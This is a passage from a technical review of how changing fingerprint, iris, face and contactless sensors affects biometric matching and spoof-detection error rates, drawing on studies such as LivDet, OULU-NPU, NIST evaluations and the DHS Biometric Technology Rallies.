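The study also shows that error rates can rise even when everyone re-enrols on a new reader, so that old and new prints come from the same device. If a company had tested Identix on the Guardian and then re-enrolled everyone on a digID, the EER would have risen from 0.40% to 2.47%. With Bozorth3, it would have risen eightfold. Re-enrolling everyone on the Seek would have multiplied the EER by about four with Identix and by two with Bozorth3.

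Some people got a better score from a mixed pair. Among men aged 18 to 29 who enrolled on the digID, Identix produced the highest score on the same reader for 55% and on the Guardian for 27%. The average error can therefore rise even when the new reader works better for some people.

Lugini, Marasco and colleagues (2013), in *Interoperability in Fingerprint Recognition*, had already studied the problem with the same collection. According to Mason and colleagues' summary of that work, match scores changed significantly between pairs of readers, and the change differed when the two readers swapped roles. The EERs in the two directions are mostly close. The largest relative gap with Identix is between the Guardian and the TouchPrint, where the EER was 2.61% with enrolment on the TouchPrint and 2.04% with enrolment on the Guardian, a difference of about three people.

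The EERs don't show what happens at an old threshold. Mason and colleagues found that mixed pairs generally had lower genuine scores and more high scores between different people, so a new threshold could recover only part of the loss. At a strict setting, before applying any correction, Marasco and colleagues measured a false match rate of 0.005% and a false non-match rate of 6.7%. Lowering the false non-match rate to 3.7% meant raising the false match rate to about 2%, or roughly 400 times as many false matches.

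The design probably exaggerates the advantage of using the same reader for both prints. Volunteers gave two sets of prints in a row on each reader, so pairs from the same reader came from fingers in nearly the same condition. More time passed between prints from different readers. Half of the volunteers were aged 27 or younger, and error rates generally rose with age, so an older workforce would have higher error rates on any of these readers.

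### Nine sensors of different kinds

AlShehri and colleagues used a public database, FingerPass, with prints from four optical and five capacitive sensors at resolutions from 250 to 700 pixels per inch. They tested Bozorth3, a commercial matcher called VeriFinger, and Minutia Cylinder-Code (MCC), which describes the neighbourhood of each minutia as a small cylinder of numbers. These are some of their EERs in per cent, where 50% is no better than guessing:

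| Sensors | VeriFinger | MCC | Bozorth3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| URU4000B alone (optical) | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| FX3000 alone (optical) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 38.5 |
| Verifier 300 alone (optical) | 0.14 | 0.90 | 2.65 |
| TCRU2C alone (capacitive) | 0.17 | 2.50 | 4.95 |
| Verifier 300 and TCRU2C | 0.33 | 2.60 | 33.5 |
| URU4000B and FX3000 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 49.7 |
| URU4000B and Verifier 300 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 34.2 |
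| URU4000B and TCRU2C | 17.4 | 28.5 | 7.9 |

With VeriFinger, the URU4000B had the lowest EER of the nine sensors when both fingerprint images came from the same sensor. When its images were matched against those from the other eight, its average EER was 24%, the second highest of the nine. A developer who chose a sensor by its same-sensor EER would therefore have picked one of the worst for matching across sensors.

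The kind of sensor was also a poor guide to the error rate between two sensors. The URU4000B and the Verifier 300 are both optical readers on which the user presses a finger, yet VeriFinger had an EER of 20.5% across them. Its EER was 0.33% across the optical Verifier 300 and the capacitive TCRU2C. AlShehri and colleagues found that optical sensors worked together better on average, with a mean EER of 5.27% for press-type optical readers. That mean includes comparisons between images from the same reader. Without them it is 7.9%, averaged over three pairs of different readers with EERs of about 0.5%, 2.5% and 20.5%.

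Differences in resolution explain more of the errors. The URU4000B records 700 pixels per inch. When VeriFinger compared its images with those from the FX3000, which records 569, the EER was 2.5%. The EER was between 17% and 28% with the five sensors at 500, and over 40% with the two at lower resolutions. An engineer could have expected more errors from reading the data sheets, but not how many more. Resolution does not explain all the results, however. The Verifier 300, at 500 pixels per inch, had an EER of 25.7% with a sensor at 363 but only 11.8% with one at 250, despite the greater mismatch. The sensor at 363 also has a smaller window, which may have mattered more.

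To test the effect of scale, AlShehri and colleagues measured the distance between ridges in both prints and resized one to match the other. For three difficult pairs of sensors, VeriFinger's EER fell from 10.6% to 3.9%, from 29.0% to 17.8% and from 38.0% to 23.2%. Scale evidently caused much of the error, but error rates after resizing were still far above those of the better readers.

In a few cases, matching prints from two different sensors produced fewer errors than matching prints from the same one. With VeriFinger, the chip with the 7 mm window had an EER of 12.9% when both prints came from the chip, but 7.3% when one came from the Verifier 300. The larger reader probably recorded whatever part of the fingertip had touched the chip, whereas two touches of the chip could record different parts. An organisation that had to keep such chips at its doors could therefore reduce errors by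 enrolling people on a large reader.

The ranking of the matchers also changed with the pair of sensors. VeriFinger was the best matcher on average and for most pairs, while Bozorth3 was the weakest on average by a wide margin. Bozorth3 had an EER of 38.5% on the FX3000 alone, but it may have misread those images, since the other two matchers had almost no trouble with them. Across the URU4000B and the TCRU2C, however, Bozorth3 had an EER of 7.9%, less than half that of VeriFinger.

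### Fingers photographed without contact

Libert and colleagues recorded the fingers of 200 NIST employees on two contact devices and six contactless ones, of which two were desktop devices and four were phone applications. They stored each person's first capture on an optical contact device as the reference. They searched for each person among these references and the prints of three million other people. A search counted as a hit if the right person's score reached the threshold.

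The table gives hit rates in per cent for a police matcher at the lower of two thresholds. "One finger" is an average over all the fingers except the thumbs.

| Device used for the search | One finger | Index and middle, right hand | Index and middle, both hands | Eight fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same contact device again | 96.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Other contact device | 91.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
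| Desktop 1 | 83.7 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Desktop 2 | 68.8 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| Phone 1 | 45.5 | 75.9 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Phone 2 | 45.8 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Phone 3 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Phone 4 | 53.3 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 89.4 |

Libert and colleagues were not surprised by the general order of the results, because errors increased as the capture method differed more from the reference device's. The two contact devices used different technologies, one optical and one electroluminescent, but their error rates differed by less than half a percentage point when the search used four or more fingers. Knowing only that a phone had captured the prints was not enough to predict the error rate, because with eight fingers one application missed about a tenth of the people and another missed more than a third.

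Using several fingers made up for much of the loss. The better desktop device missed 16% of searches with one finger but about 1% with the index and middle fingers of both hands, close to the rate for contact devices. The best phone application, however, did worse with eight fingers than with four, and the team notes that it is hard to keep four fingers in focus at once with a phone camera. The one-finger figures are somewhat pessimistic because they include little fingers, which scored poorly on every device and which few systems would rely on alone.

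The stricter threshold lowered the hit rate much more on some devices than on others. For one finger, the rate fell from 96.0% to 91.9% when the original contact device supplied the new print, but from 45.5% to 26.5% with the first phone application. A manager who had seen only the contact results would have expected the stricter threshold to lose few matches. A second, commercial matcher did much worse than the police matcher on prints from this phone application. Libert and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suspect that the commercial matcher relies more on the centre of the print.

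The experiment included about 200 people, so one person's result changes the hit rate for a combination of fingers by half a percentage point. It also provided little information about false positives, because it could only show that they occur in at most about 1.5% of searches.

Orandi, Libert and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Contactless Fingerprint Imagery on Matcher Performance*, used 193 of the same volunteers to examine how much a matcher's configuration matters. They ran one commercial police matcher in its Ten-Print mode, for full sets of prints, and its Mobile ID mode, for the fewer or smaller prints that officers collect with portable readers. The team used prints from each device in turn as the references and searched them with eight fingers from every device.

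In Ten-Print mode, at the threshold for accepting a match without human review, combinations of contact captures missed at most 0.5% of people, while the best contactless device missed 1.6%. In Mobile ID mode, at that mode's own threshold, 19 of 72 combinations had no misses, including some that involved phone applications. With the same thresholds for both modes, Mobile ID was more accurate in 68 cases and Ten-Print in 14. Poor contactless images also slowed the search, more so in Ten-Print mode.

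The penalty for a contactless device clearly depended on the configuration. Orandi and colleagues suggest that Mobile ID benefits from being able to work with less of each print. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure false positives, so part of the apparent improvement could come from higher scores for all pairs, including wrong ones.

A further NIST study found that successive captures on the same contact device varied less than those on the contactless ones. NIST therefore rejected the idea that photographs are more consistent than pressed prints because nothing deforms the skin. In another follow-up, Orandi, Libert and colleagues note that contactless devices can also pick up fingernails and background, and that distortion is worst around the edges of the print. A new sensor may therefore remove one known source of error but introduce several others.

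### Iris cameras and the software behind them

In *A Cross-Sensor Evaluation of Three Commercial Iris Cameras for Iris Biometrics*, Connaughton, Sgroi and colleagues found that results depended strongly on the pairing of camera and software. Elastic skin cannot explain this, because an iris camera never touches the eye. The team collected 23,444 images of 510 people with three commercial cameras, placed in a row at equal distances from the lights. The images came from four sessions over 12 weeks. They compared only images from different sessions, so pairs from one camera had no advantage from being taken minutes apart, unlike those in the study of optical fingerprint readers.

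Three matching algorithms, two of them commercial, then processed the images. The table ranks the cameras and pairs by the share of genuine comparisons accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

| Algorithm | One camera, best to worst | Two cameras, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 |
| A2 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 |
| A3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 3 |

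With A1, the result for every mixed pair of cameras fell between the results for the two cameras alone. An organisation with an old, weaker camera could therefore add a better one and expect an improvement, even while it kept the old references. With A2, camera 2 did better than camera 1, but comparisons between them did worse than either camera alone. An organisation that tested camera 2 only by itself would have had reason to buy it, and errors would then have risen for everyone whose reference came from camera 1.

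Camera 3 was the worst of the three with every algorithm, and its images had the smallest irises, with a radius of about 117 pixels compared with about 132 on camera 1. Surprisingly, with A3, comparisons between cameras 1 and 3 did better than those between cameras 1 and 2, and better than comparisons within camera 2 or within camera 3. Connaughton and colleagues suggest that A3 may be more sensitive to factors such as lighting or pupil size. Pupil size alone does not explain the order, because cameras 2 and 3 had the most similar pupil sizes relative to the iris but were the worst pair for A3.

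Images from which an algorithm could not extract features were never compared. A3 failed on 84 images, 66 of them from camera 2, whereas A1 failed on only four, so these failures, too, depended on the combination of camera and algorithm. The algorithms also discarded some low-confidence comparisons, which the published rates leave out. These losses probably do not change the main ranking, because they were small compared with the total of more than 23,000 images.

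Connaughton and colleagues advise buyers to evaluate a camera and an algorithm together and not to infer cross-sensor performance from a camera's own results. With A1 and A2, the order of the cameras in single-camera tests did predict the order of the mixed pairs. But nothing in those tests would have helped a buyer distinguish A1 from A3. The cameras ranked in the same order with both, yet the best mixed pair was different.

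### Limits of recording everyone on every sensor

These experiments include hundreds of people but only a few sensors. Counting pairs can make the sample of sensors look larger than it is. Nine sensors form 36 mixed pairs, but the URU4000B is in eight of them, so one unusual device can account for many of the bad results. Mason and colleagues used the same unit of each reader throughout, which leaves out wear, dirt and differences between units of the same model.

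The volunteers were cooperative and unhurried. At West Virginia University they were mostly students compensated for an hour of their time, and at NIST they were employees in a room with only a few people at once. Orandi and colleagues acknowledge that contactless capture in real settings may involve difficulties that did not arise in their study. Scanning travellers in a queue, or use by police officers outdoors in the rain, could make a sensitive device perform much worse while hardly affecting a robust one, so the ranking of the devices might change.

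Recording the same people also does not show why a matcher does badly on a particular reader. When Identix had a higher EER on the digID than on the Guardian, the digID may have taken poorer images, or its images may have differed from those Identix's developers had used. The first cause calls for a better reader, and the second for more varied development data. None of these experiments controlled which sensors supplied the matchers' development data. To separate the causes, researchers have to train a model themselves on data from some sensors and test it on data from one they left out.

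## Spoof detectors tested on a sensor left out of training

Many experiments have tested face and fingerprint spoof detectors on a sensor left out of training, because public collections of live and fake samples often record which sensor took each image.

Spoof detection is also unusually sensitive to the sensor. A fake finger copies the ridges of an enrolled person, so the minutiae hardly help to tell it from a live one. The detector has to rely on finer texture, which also depends on the reader. Grosz, Chugh and Jain (2020), in *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, show live prints from six readers with visibly different textures and offer this as one explanation for poor results on new readers.

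Staff soon complain if a new fingerprint reader makes the matcher reject them more often, but nobody reports a fake finger that was accepted, so spoof detection errors can go unnoticed. If a building has several kinds of reader, an attacker can also choose which door to try, so the error rate on the worst reader matters more than the average.

A good test result therefore applies to the hardware tested. A team at the University of Southern California built two copies of its experimental sensors and sent one to an outside laboratory, where the spoof detectors were over 99% accurate on fingers and irises and made no mistakes on faces. *Sensors and Sensibility* (Bhagi, 2020) reports that the team had to keep the two copies as similar as possible, and that its own hardware changes had made earlier data partly inconsistent with later data. If a buyer relied on such a result, or on a certificate,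 for a different reader, the detector might accept fakes that it had caught in the test.

### Training on one reader and testing on another

Most of the fingerprint data come from LivDet, a competition between spoof detectors held every two years since 2009. Its organisers say it is not an official quality certification. In *An Open Patch Generator based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Rai, Anshul and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on images from each of the four optical readers of LivDet 2015 in turn. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

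| Training reader | Tested on CrossMatch | Tested on Digital Persona | Tested on GreenBit | Tested on HiScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossMatch | 97.51 | 52.38 | 59.17 | 57.95 |
| Digital Persona | 70.14 | 93.50 | 74.89 | 60.12 |
| GreenBit | 71.23 | 87.47 | 97.63 | 70.44 |
| HiScan | 63.38 | 81.66 | 85.32 | 96.18 |

Accuracy averaged 96.20% when detectors were trained and tested on the same reader, and 69.51% over the twelve pairs of different readers. The same-reader results did not indicate which training reader would be the better choice. Detectors trained on CrossMatch and GreenBit were both about 97.5% accurate on images from their own reader, but on Digital Persona images the CrossMatch detector was 52.38% accurate and the GreenBit detector 87.47%.

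Swapping the training and test readers changes the accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. Training on HiScan and testing on Digital Persona gave 81.66%, while the reverse gave 60.12%. A measure of how different two readers' images look therefore can't predict accuracy by itself if it has the same value in both directions.

The lowest figures may be worse than they seem. Rai and colleagues define accuracy as 100 minus the plain average of the two error rates, so a detector that called every finger fake would score 50%. But most of their same-reader figures match an average weighted by the number of images. On every reader except CrossMatch, the test set has 1,000 live and 1,500 fake prints, so the same detector would score 60% with that weighting. If the weighting also applies to the other pairs, all three detectors trained on CrossMatch did worse than one that called every finger fake. The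 table doesn't show whether they mostly accepted fakes or rejected live fingers, which a security manager would need to know.

Some tests changed the fake materials or the image resolution as well as the reader. Some of the CrossMatch fakes were made of different materials from the others. The remaining three readers share a list of materials, and accuracy averages 76.7% across pairs of them, compared with 62.4% for the six pairs that include CrossMatch. HiScan records 1,000 pixels per inch, and the others record 500. The network examines patches 96 pixels wide, which cover about 5 mm of skin at 500 pixels per inch and half that on HiScan unless software rescales them. GreenBit and Digital Persona share both the resolution and the materials, yet accuracy was 87.47% when the network was trained on one and tested on the other, and 74.89% when the two were swapped.

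Rai and colleagues also added computer-generated fakes to the training data. The software that produced them was trained on data from every reader except the one under test, so even a detector "trained on CrossMatch" was indirectly exposed to data from other readers. Without this exposure, the results might have been worse.

The figures for a given pair of sensors changed little between the LivDet 2017 and 2019 data. Training on GreenBit and testing on Digital Persona gave 88.0% with the 2017 data and 88.1% with the 2019 data, and the reverse gave 80.3% and 79.7%. Every pair that included the Orcanthus, a thermal reader, was between 50% and 59%. The similar results across the two datasets suggest that the large differences between pairs are repeatable, at least for one type of network.

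These results do not carry over to other detectors. Rai and colleagues compare their network with two earlier ones on LivDet 2017, and all three average between 94% and 95.5% when trained and tested on the same reader. When trained on the Orcanthus and tested on the GreenBit, the two earlier detectors scored 69% and 70%, and the new network scored 50%. The direction that works better can also differ between detectors. One of the earlier detectors did better when trained on the Digital Persona and tested on the GreenBit (87.9%) than the other way round (80.4%), while the new network showed the opposite pattern.

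### Leaving out one reader at a time

A developer who expects a spoof detector to be used with new sensors would normally train it on more than one. A leave-one-sensor-out test imitates this situation. With four sensors, researchers train on three and test on the fourth, then repeat until they have left out each sensor once. The spread of the four results matters as much as their average, although four results are a small basis for predicting the error on a fifth sensor.

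Grosz and colleagues trained each detector on three of the LivDet 2015 readers and tested it on a reader left out of training. They also tested it on new images from the three training readers to measure its performance under familiar conditions. To separate the effect of a new reader from that of new materials, they removed from the left-out reader's test set every fake made of a material missing from the training data. They tested those fakes separately.

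The table below shows the percentage of fakes detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.2% of live fingers. The fakes were made from materials that were also in the training data. The detectors in the last two columns were also given 100 live and 100 fake prints from the "left-out" reader.

| Left-out reader | Three training readers | Left-out reader | With adversarial training | With 200 images | With 200 images, style transfer and adversarial training |
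|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiScan | 90.3 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 92.8 |
| CrossMatch | 88.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Digital Persona | 98.4 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 59.1 | 87.6 |
| GreenBit | 92.8 | 70.7 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 93.8 |
| Average | 92.4 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 83.0 | 92.9 |

The average detection rate fell from 92.4% to 40.0% on a new reader, but no single reader was near that average. On two of the new readers, the rate fell by between 15 and 22 points. On the other two, the detectors missed about 90% or more of the fakes, even though one of those detectors had the best result of all on its training readers, 98.4%.

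The strict threshold exaggerates the contrast. Each reader has only 1,000 or 1,500 live test prints, so a 0.2% false alarm rate means wrongly rejecting just two or three of them. A few odd live prints can therefore move the threshold a long way and turn a mediocre detector into a useless one. A building with thousands of visitors a day may still need such a threshold, because a 2% false alarm rate would stop dozens of honest people.

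Adversarial training is meant to make the network ignore which reader took the image. One part of the network turns the print into a list of numbers, and a second part decides from these whether the finger is live. A third part, the adversary, tries to guess the reader from the same numbers. The first part learns to minimise

−log *q*(correct answer) + α Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *q*(correct answer) is the probability that the second part gives to the true label, live or fake, *q*ᵢ is the probability that the adversary gives to reader *i*, and α is 0.1. The sum is smallest when the adversary considers all the training readers equally likely, that is, when it can only guess.

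By itself, training the network to hide the differences between readers barely changed the average on new readers, which went from 40.0% to 39.8%. It helped on HiScan but hurt on GreenBit. This is probably because the network learns to hide the differences between three known readers, and a fourth may differ in some other way.

The 200 images from the new reader accounted for most of the improvement and raised the average to 83.0%. Grosz and colleagues then used style transfer, in which software redraws existing training prints with the texture of the new reader, and reached 88.4%. Adding adversarial training raised the rate to 92.9%, as good as on the familiar readers. However, the new reader is then no longer unseen, because someone has to obtain it and record fakes on it before the detector goes into use.

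The last gain of 4.6 points is less certain than the rest. When Grosz and colleagues varied the number of HiScan images, simply adding them gave detection rates of 90.2% with 50 of each kind, 84.8% with 100 and 95.3% with 250. More images should not have lowered the rate, so differences of about five points may be due to chance.

Another type of network performed no worse on the new reader, detecting 65.3% of fakes on its three training readers and 76.0% on HiScan. The original network detected 25 percentage points more on the training readers but about the same share on HiScan (75.2%). A developer who compared the two only on familiar readers would have seen a clear advantage for the original network that did not carry over to HiScan.

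Detection was harder when the new reader used a different technology. After training on all four optical readers, the detector caught 0.6% of the fakes on a Lumidigm reader, which photographs the finger under several kinds of light. With 200 images from that reader and both additional methods, it caught 88.6%. On the LivDet 2017 readers, the same approach caught only 36.5%, but the basic detector caught only 41.4% there even on readers used in its training.

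### The competitions of 2023 and 2025

Later rounds of LivDet included readers that entrants knew little about. In 2023, entrants received live and fake prints from a Green Bit and a Dermalog reader, but only live prints from two undeclared devices, a Jenetric and an Integrated Biometrics Watson Mini. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with a threshold fixed in advance, the 17 detectors accepted 14.91% of fakes on the declared readers and 39.58% on the undeclared ones.

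On average, the detectors accepted about 24% of fakes on the Green Bit, 6% on the Dermalog, 25% on the Jenetric and 54% on the Watson Mini (averages calculated from the published results). They did hardly worse on the undeclared Jenetric than on the familiar Green Bit, so the Watson Mini accounts for most of the increase. It is the only one of the four readers that the organisers do not class as purely optical.

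For two entries from Peking University, results on the declared readers were a poor guide to results on the Watson Mini. Both entries used a reduced training set, which in this competition typically meant leaving out the undeclared readers. The first accepted 9% of fakes on average across the four tests on declared readers, but 83% on the Watson Mini. The second accepted 15% on average across the same four tests and 8.5% on the Watson Mini. The first also rejected more live fingers on the Watson Mini, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation.

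The winning detector, also from Peking, was trained only on the two declared readers and accepted at most 4.4% of fakes on either undeclared one. But it rejected 11% of live fingers on the Watson Mini, compared with at most 0.2% on the declared readers. A detector can evidently stay fairly secure on a new reader while rejecting more live fingers.

In 2025, the organisers supplied no training data and added fingerprints photographed with phones. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports only one entry for these, from the company Dermalog. It classified 96% to 99.8% of images correctly on two iPhones and a Samsung phone, but only 56% on a Huawei phone left out of training, where it accepted 0.12% of fakes and rejected 93.47% of live fingers. One of the 2023 entries, from the University of Naples, had made the opposite error on the Watson Mini, also a new sensor, where it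 accepted every fake and rejected no live finger.

The Huawei images came from the University of Cagliari, and the others from Clarkson University in the United States. The rooms, lighting and volunteers changed along with the phone, so the phone is an obvious possible cause of the difference in results, but not the only one.

### Leaving out a phone camera

The University of Oulu's face dataset, *OULU-NPU*, offers a cleaner test. It contains 4,950 videos of real faces and of faces on paper or a screen. In *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios*, Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues (2017) report that 55 people used the front cameras of six smartphones in three sessions with different lighting. The attacks used two printers and two displays.

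In Protocol III of the collection, developers train a detector on videos from five phones and test it on the sixth, leaving out each phone in turn. The sessions, printers and displays are the same in training and testing. The people in the test are new, but each person was recorded with every phone. Developers set the threshold using separate videos from the five training phones, so the detector has to work on the sixth without adjustment. The reported error is the average of the share of real faces rejected and the share of attacks accepted for whichever type of attack succeeds most often. Protocol IV changes the session, the printer and the display as well as the phone.

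Errors on this collection are now low. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) reports an average error below 0.6% on part of it, where the best earlier method had 0.9%, and calls Protocol IV the hardest of the four. On Protocol IV, one version of the detector in *Enhancing Learnable Descriptive Convolutional Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) averaged 2.51%. That test has only 20 real and 40 attack videos per phone, so one misclassified video per phone would produce an error of 2.5%. Further progress would be hard to measure on this collection, and its six phones, all priced between €250 and €600, cover a narrow range of cameras.

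Recent work with foundation models, large networks already trained on general images, often leaves out an entire collection instead. Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) adapted one such model to spoof detection in *DINOFAS*. When they trained it on three face collections and tested it on a fourth, the average of the two error rates was 9.09%. When they trained it only on artificial faces, the average was 21.41% over four real collections. An older network in the same comparison, trained on the same artificial faces, had an error of 8.9% on one collection and 39.2% on another. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) uses the same design and also tests models trained on only two collections.

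These errors are several times as large as those on OULU-NPU. Part of the difference must come from the greater variety of cameras, but lighting, faces and attacks also change, and a test that leaves out an entire collection cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Sensors, materials and collection sites

Most of these tests may measure the effect of changing laboratories rather than sensors. The *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) describes how successive rounds introduced new scanners together with new materials and new ways of making fakes. Different operators may also produce better or worse fakes on each device.

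Grosz and colleagues separated the effect of the material from that of the reader fairly well. When they tested only fakes of unfamiliar materials on the left-out reader, the average detection rate was 38.0%, compared with 40.0% for familiar ones. The reader therefore mattered far more than the material. However, the comparison is informative for only two readers, because on the other two the detector missed nearly every fake, even of familiar materials. On HiScan, unfamiliar materials lowered the rate from 75.2% to 63.9%, and on GreenBit they made little difference.

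The 2023 competition has a similar weakness, because the fakes on the undeclared readers all came from one attack method, while those on the declared readers came from two. But the detectors accepted only about 15% of the fakes from that same method on the declared readers, so the method alone does not explain the 40% accepted on the undeclared ones. In 2025, though, the attack method made a large difference even without a change of reader. On both contact readers, one detector accepted about 7% of conventional fakes and between 46% and 49% of the other fakes.

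Nobody has ruled out the effects of operators and collection sites in the fingerprint tests. OULU-NPU comes closest to controlling for such effects, since the same people used every phone in the same sessions. On that dataset, the best detectors now cope well with a new camera. But two phone cameras have much more in common than an optical and a thermal fingerprint reader, so this result doesn't show that the fingerprint failures were all due to something other than the sensor change.

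Testing on new data can also reveal errors that testing on held-out parts of existing data does not. *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Generalizability and Explainability* describes spoof detectors for photographed fingers with an equal error rate below 0.1% on every group held out from four existing databases, but 4.14% on a newly captured database.

The objection matters most to an engineer trying to fix the errors, since correcting for the reader's texture will not help if unfamiliar fakes are the cause. A buyer faces all the changes at once, because a new installation brings different users, lighting and attackers as well as a new reader.

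## Trials of complete camera systems, and records from systems in use

The spoof detection experiments used stored images, so they could not count people for whom a device captured no usable image. Cook and colleagues point out in their study of two face-capture kiosks that such failures are often the main source of error when a system has to process many people quickly. Counting these failures requires either trials of complete systems with volunteers or good records from systems in use.

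### The Biometric Technology Rallies

Since 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security has run scenario tests with volunteers, called Biometric Technology Rallies. Companies install camera systems at the Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro, and the systems have to photograph people quickly and without staff. The testers know who each volunteer is, so they can tell whether a match is right. They publish the results under code names, though some companies later reveal theirs.

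According to Biometric Update's *DHS very pleased with Biometric Technology Rally results*, 364 volunteers tried systems from 11 companies during the first Rally, which lasted ten days. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted people to be able to understand and use each system within five seconds. It concluded that matching errors had become much rarer, but that many systems still had trouble obtaining images quickly and reliably.

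That Rally tested only the camera systems. Later Rallies also accepted matchers from other companies, and the testers ran the images from each camera system through many of them. If a camera system does badly with every matcher, a new matcher is unlikely to help, but if it does badly with only one, the pairing may be at fault. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate (2022), which runs the Rallies, warns that components can interact unexpectedly and cause systematic errors throughout a system.

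Besides the sensor, a camera system in a Rally can include lamps, a screen, instructions to the user, and software that finds the face and decides whether the picture is good enough. When the department blames "the camera" for an error, any of these parts may be responsible.

### Eleven camera systems with one matcher

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed the first Rally. Eleven commercial systems photographed 363 people, and a single commercial matcher computed all comparison scores. The team used the enrolment photographs to estimate how much light each person's skin reflected, and looked for factors associated with slower captures or lower scores.

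Age, gender, height and glasses all had effects, but skin reflectance had the strongest. People with darker skin took longer to get through and got lower scores when the matcher compared two images of them. Skin reflectance was also the only factor whose effect on the scores varied between systems. The effect was larger on the less accurate systems and almost negligible on the most accurate one.

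The matcher was the same throughout, so the variation must come from how the systems captured the images. Someone who tested this matcher with only the best camera system would have concluded that it worked about equally well for all skin tones, but with a worse system the results would have suggested that it was biased. However, a lower score does not always lead to a rejection.

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera system and matcher from the 2019 and 2020 Rallies, which had 422 and 560 participants. For each combination, they fitted an equation of the form

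score = β₀ + β₁ gender + β₂ eyewear + β₃ race + β₄ eye colour + β₅ handedness + β₆ age + β₇ height + β₈ face lightness

and then dropped the factors that did not improve the fit enough to justify keeping them. Face lightness remained in 61% of the equations. Race remained in only 6%, and never without face lightness. This suggests that the amount of light reaching the camera matters more than the group to which a person belongs.

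Some of these effects have causes other than the camera. Men scored higher than women in many combinations, but gender remained in fewer than half as many equations when the stored photographs were taken the same day. Sirotin and Vemury conclude that changes in people's appearance over time cause much of this effect. Taller people often had lower scores, probably because of the camera's mounting height, which an installer can change without replacing the camera.

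Skin tone most likely affects a camera's images through exposure. In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) measured the skin of more than 1,000 volunteers with a colour meter. On a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, lightness ranged from 23 to 66. By the standard formula for this scale, the lightest skin reflects about nine times as much light as the darkest. A camera that sets its exposure for one end of this range can easily over- or underexpose faces at the other.

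Calibration may make this worse. The patches closest to skin colours on a classic colour chart range only from 36 to 65, so the darkest of them reflects more than twice as much light as the darkest skin in the sample. Vemury and Sirotin found colour and exposure errors in images from commercial systems. Skin tone affected the scores in 85 of the 158 combinations they examined, and the relationship varied between camera systems. Within groups, the effect appeared among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as White.

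### Whether the camera or the matcher caused the errors

In the 2019 Rally, the department tested 97 combinations of capture system and matcher, using faces, irises and fingerprints. Defense Daily's *In Biometric Rally, The Combination Of Capture And Matching Systems Is Critical* reports that the right pairing was important for performance. But a good enough capture system could make the choice of matcher less important. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reports that four matchers identified every person correctly when paired with the same capture system.

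The 2021 Rally combined five face cameras with ten matchers and had 601 participants, some of whom wore masks. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports that three quarters of the errors occurred while the systems were taking photographs and one quarter during matching. The systems correctly identified 95% of people without masks on average, but 86% of those with masks. The rate was 97% for people with lighter skin and 93% for those with darker skin. The best combination made no errors among people with darker skin, so the difference was avoidable.

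In the 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, camera systems had to photograph small groups of people on the move while ignoring bystanders who had not agreed to take part. The test involved 575 volunteers, four camera systems and ten matchers, according to the DHS press release carried by SecurityInfoWatch, *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. The best combination identified about 97% of people in groups of two or four.

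Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that most errors occurred during image capture in 36 of the 40 combinations, and that the Department of Homeland Security attributed 97% of all errors to the camera. Seventeen combinations identified at least 95% of people, but none reached the goal of 99%, although most of the matchers reached it by themselves.

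Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally* reports that a matcher from the company Paravision identified 99.8% of people on three of the four camera systems. That rate must leave out people without a usable photograph, because no complete combination identified more than 97.4%. A test of this matcher on stored photographs would probably have predicted its accuracy on new photographs quite well. However, an airport could have learned very little from that test about how many travellers the whole system would fail to identify.

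This is evidence against a broad version of the claim. A strong matcher can work almost equally well with several cameras that did not supply its training data, if the images are reasonably good. Paravision may have trained on images from similar devices, but nothing suggests that it tuned the matcher to each camera system in the Rally.

The percentages separate camera errors from matcher errors less clearly than they appear to, because each failure is assigned to the stage at which it occurs. If a system passes on a badly underexposed photograph, the result may be counted as a matching error, although a better exposure would have prevented it. A strict quality check may also reject a picture that a good matcher could have recognised, and that failure is counted against the camera.

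The camera's share of the errors rose from three quarters in 2021 to 97% in 2022, but masks made matching harder in 2021 and moving groups made capture harder in 2022. The increase therefore does not show that cameras became worse or that matchers improved by that much. The 2022 figure also comes from only four camera systems, because two of the six the department selected dropped out before testing.

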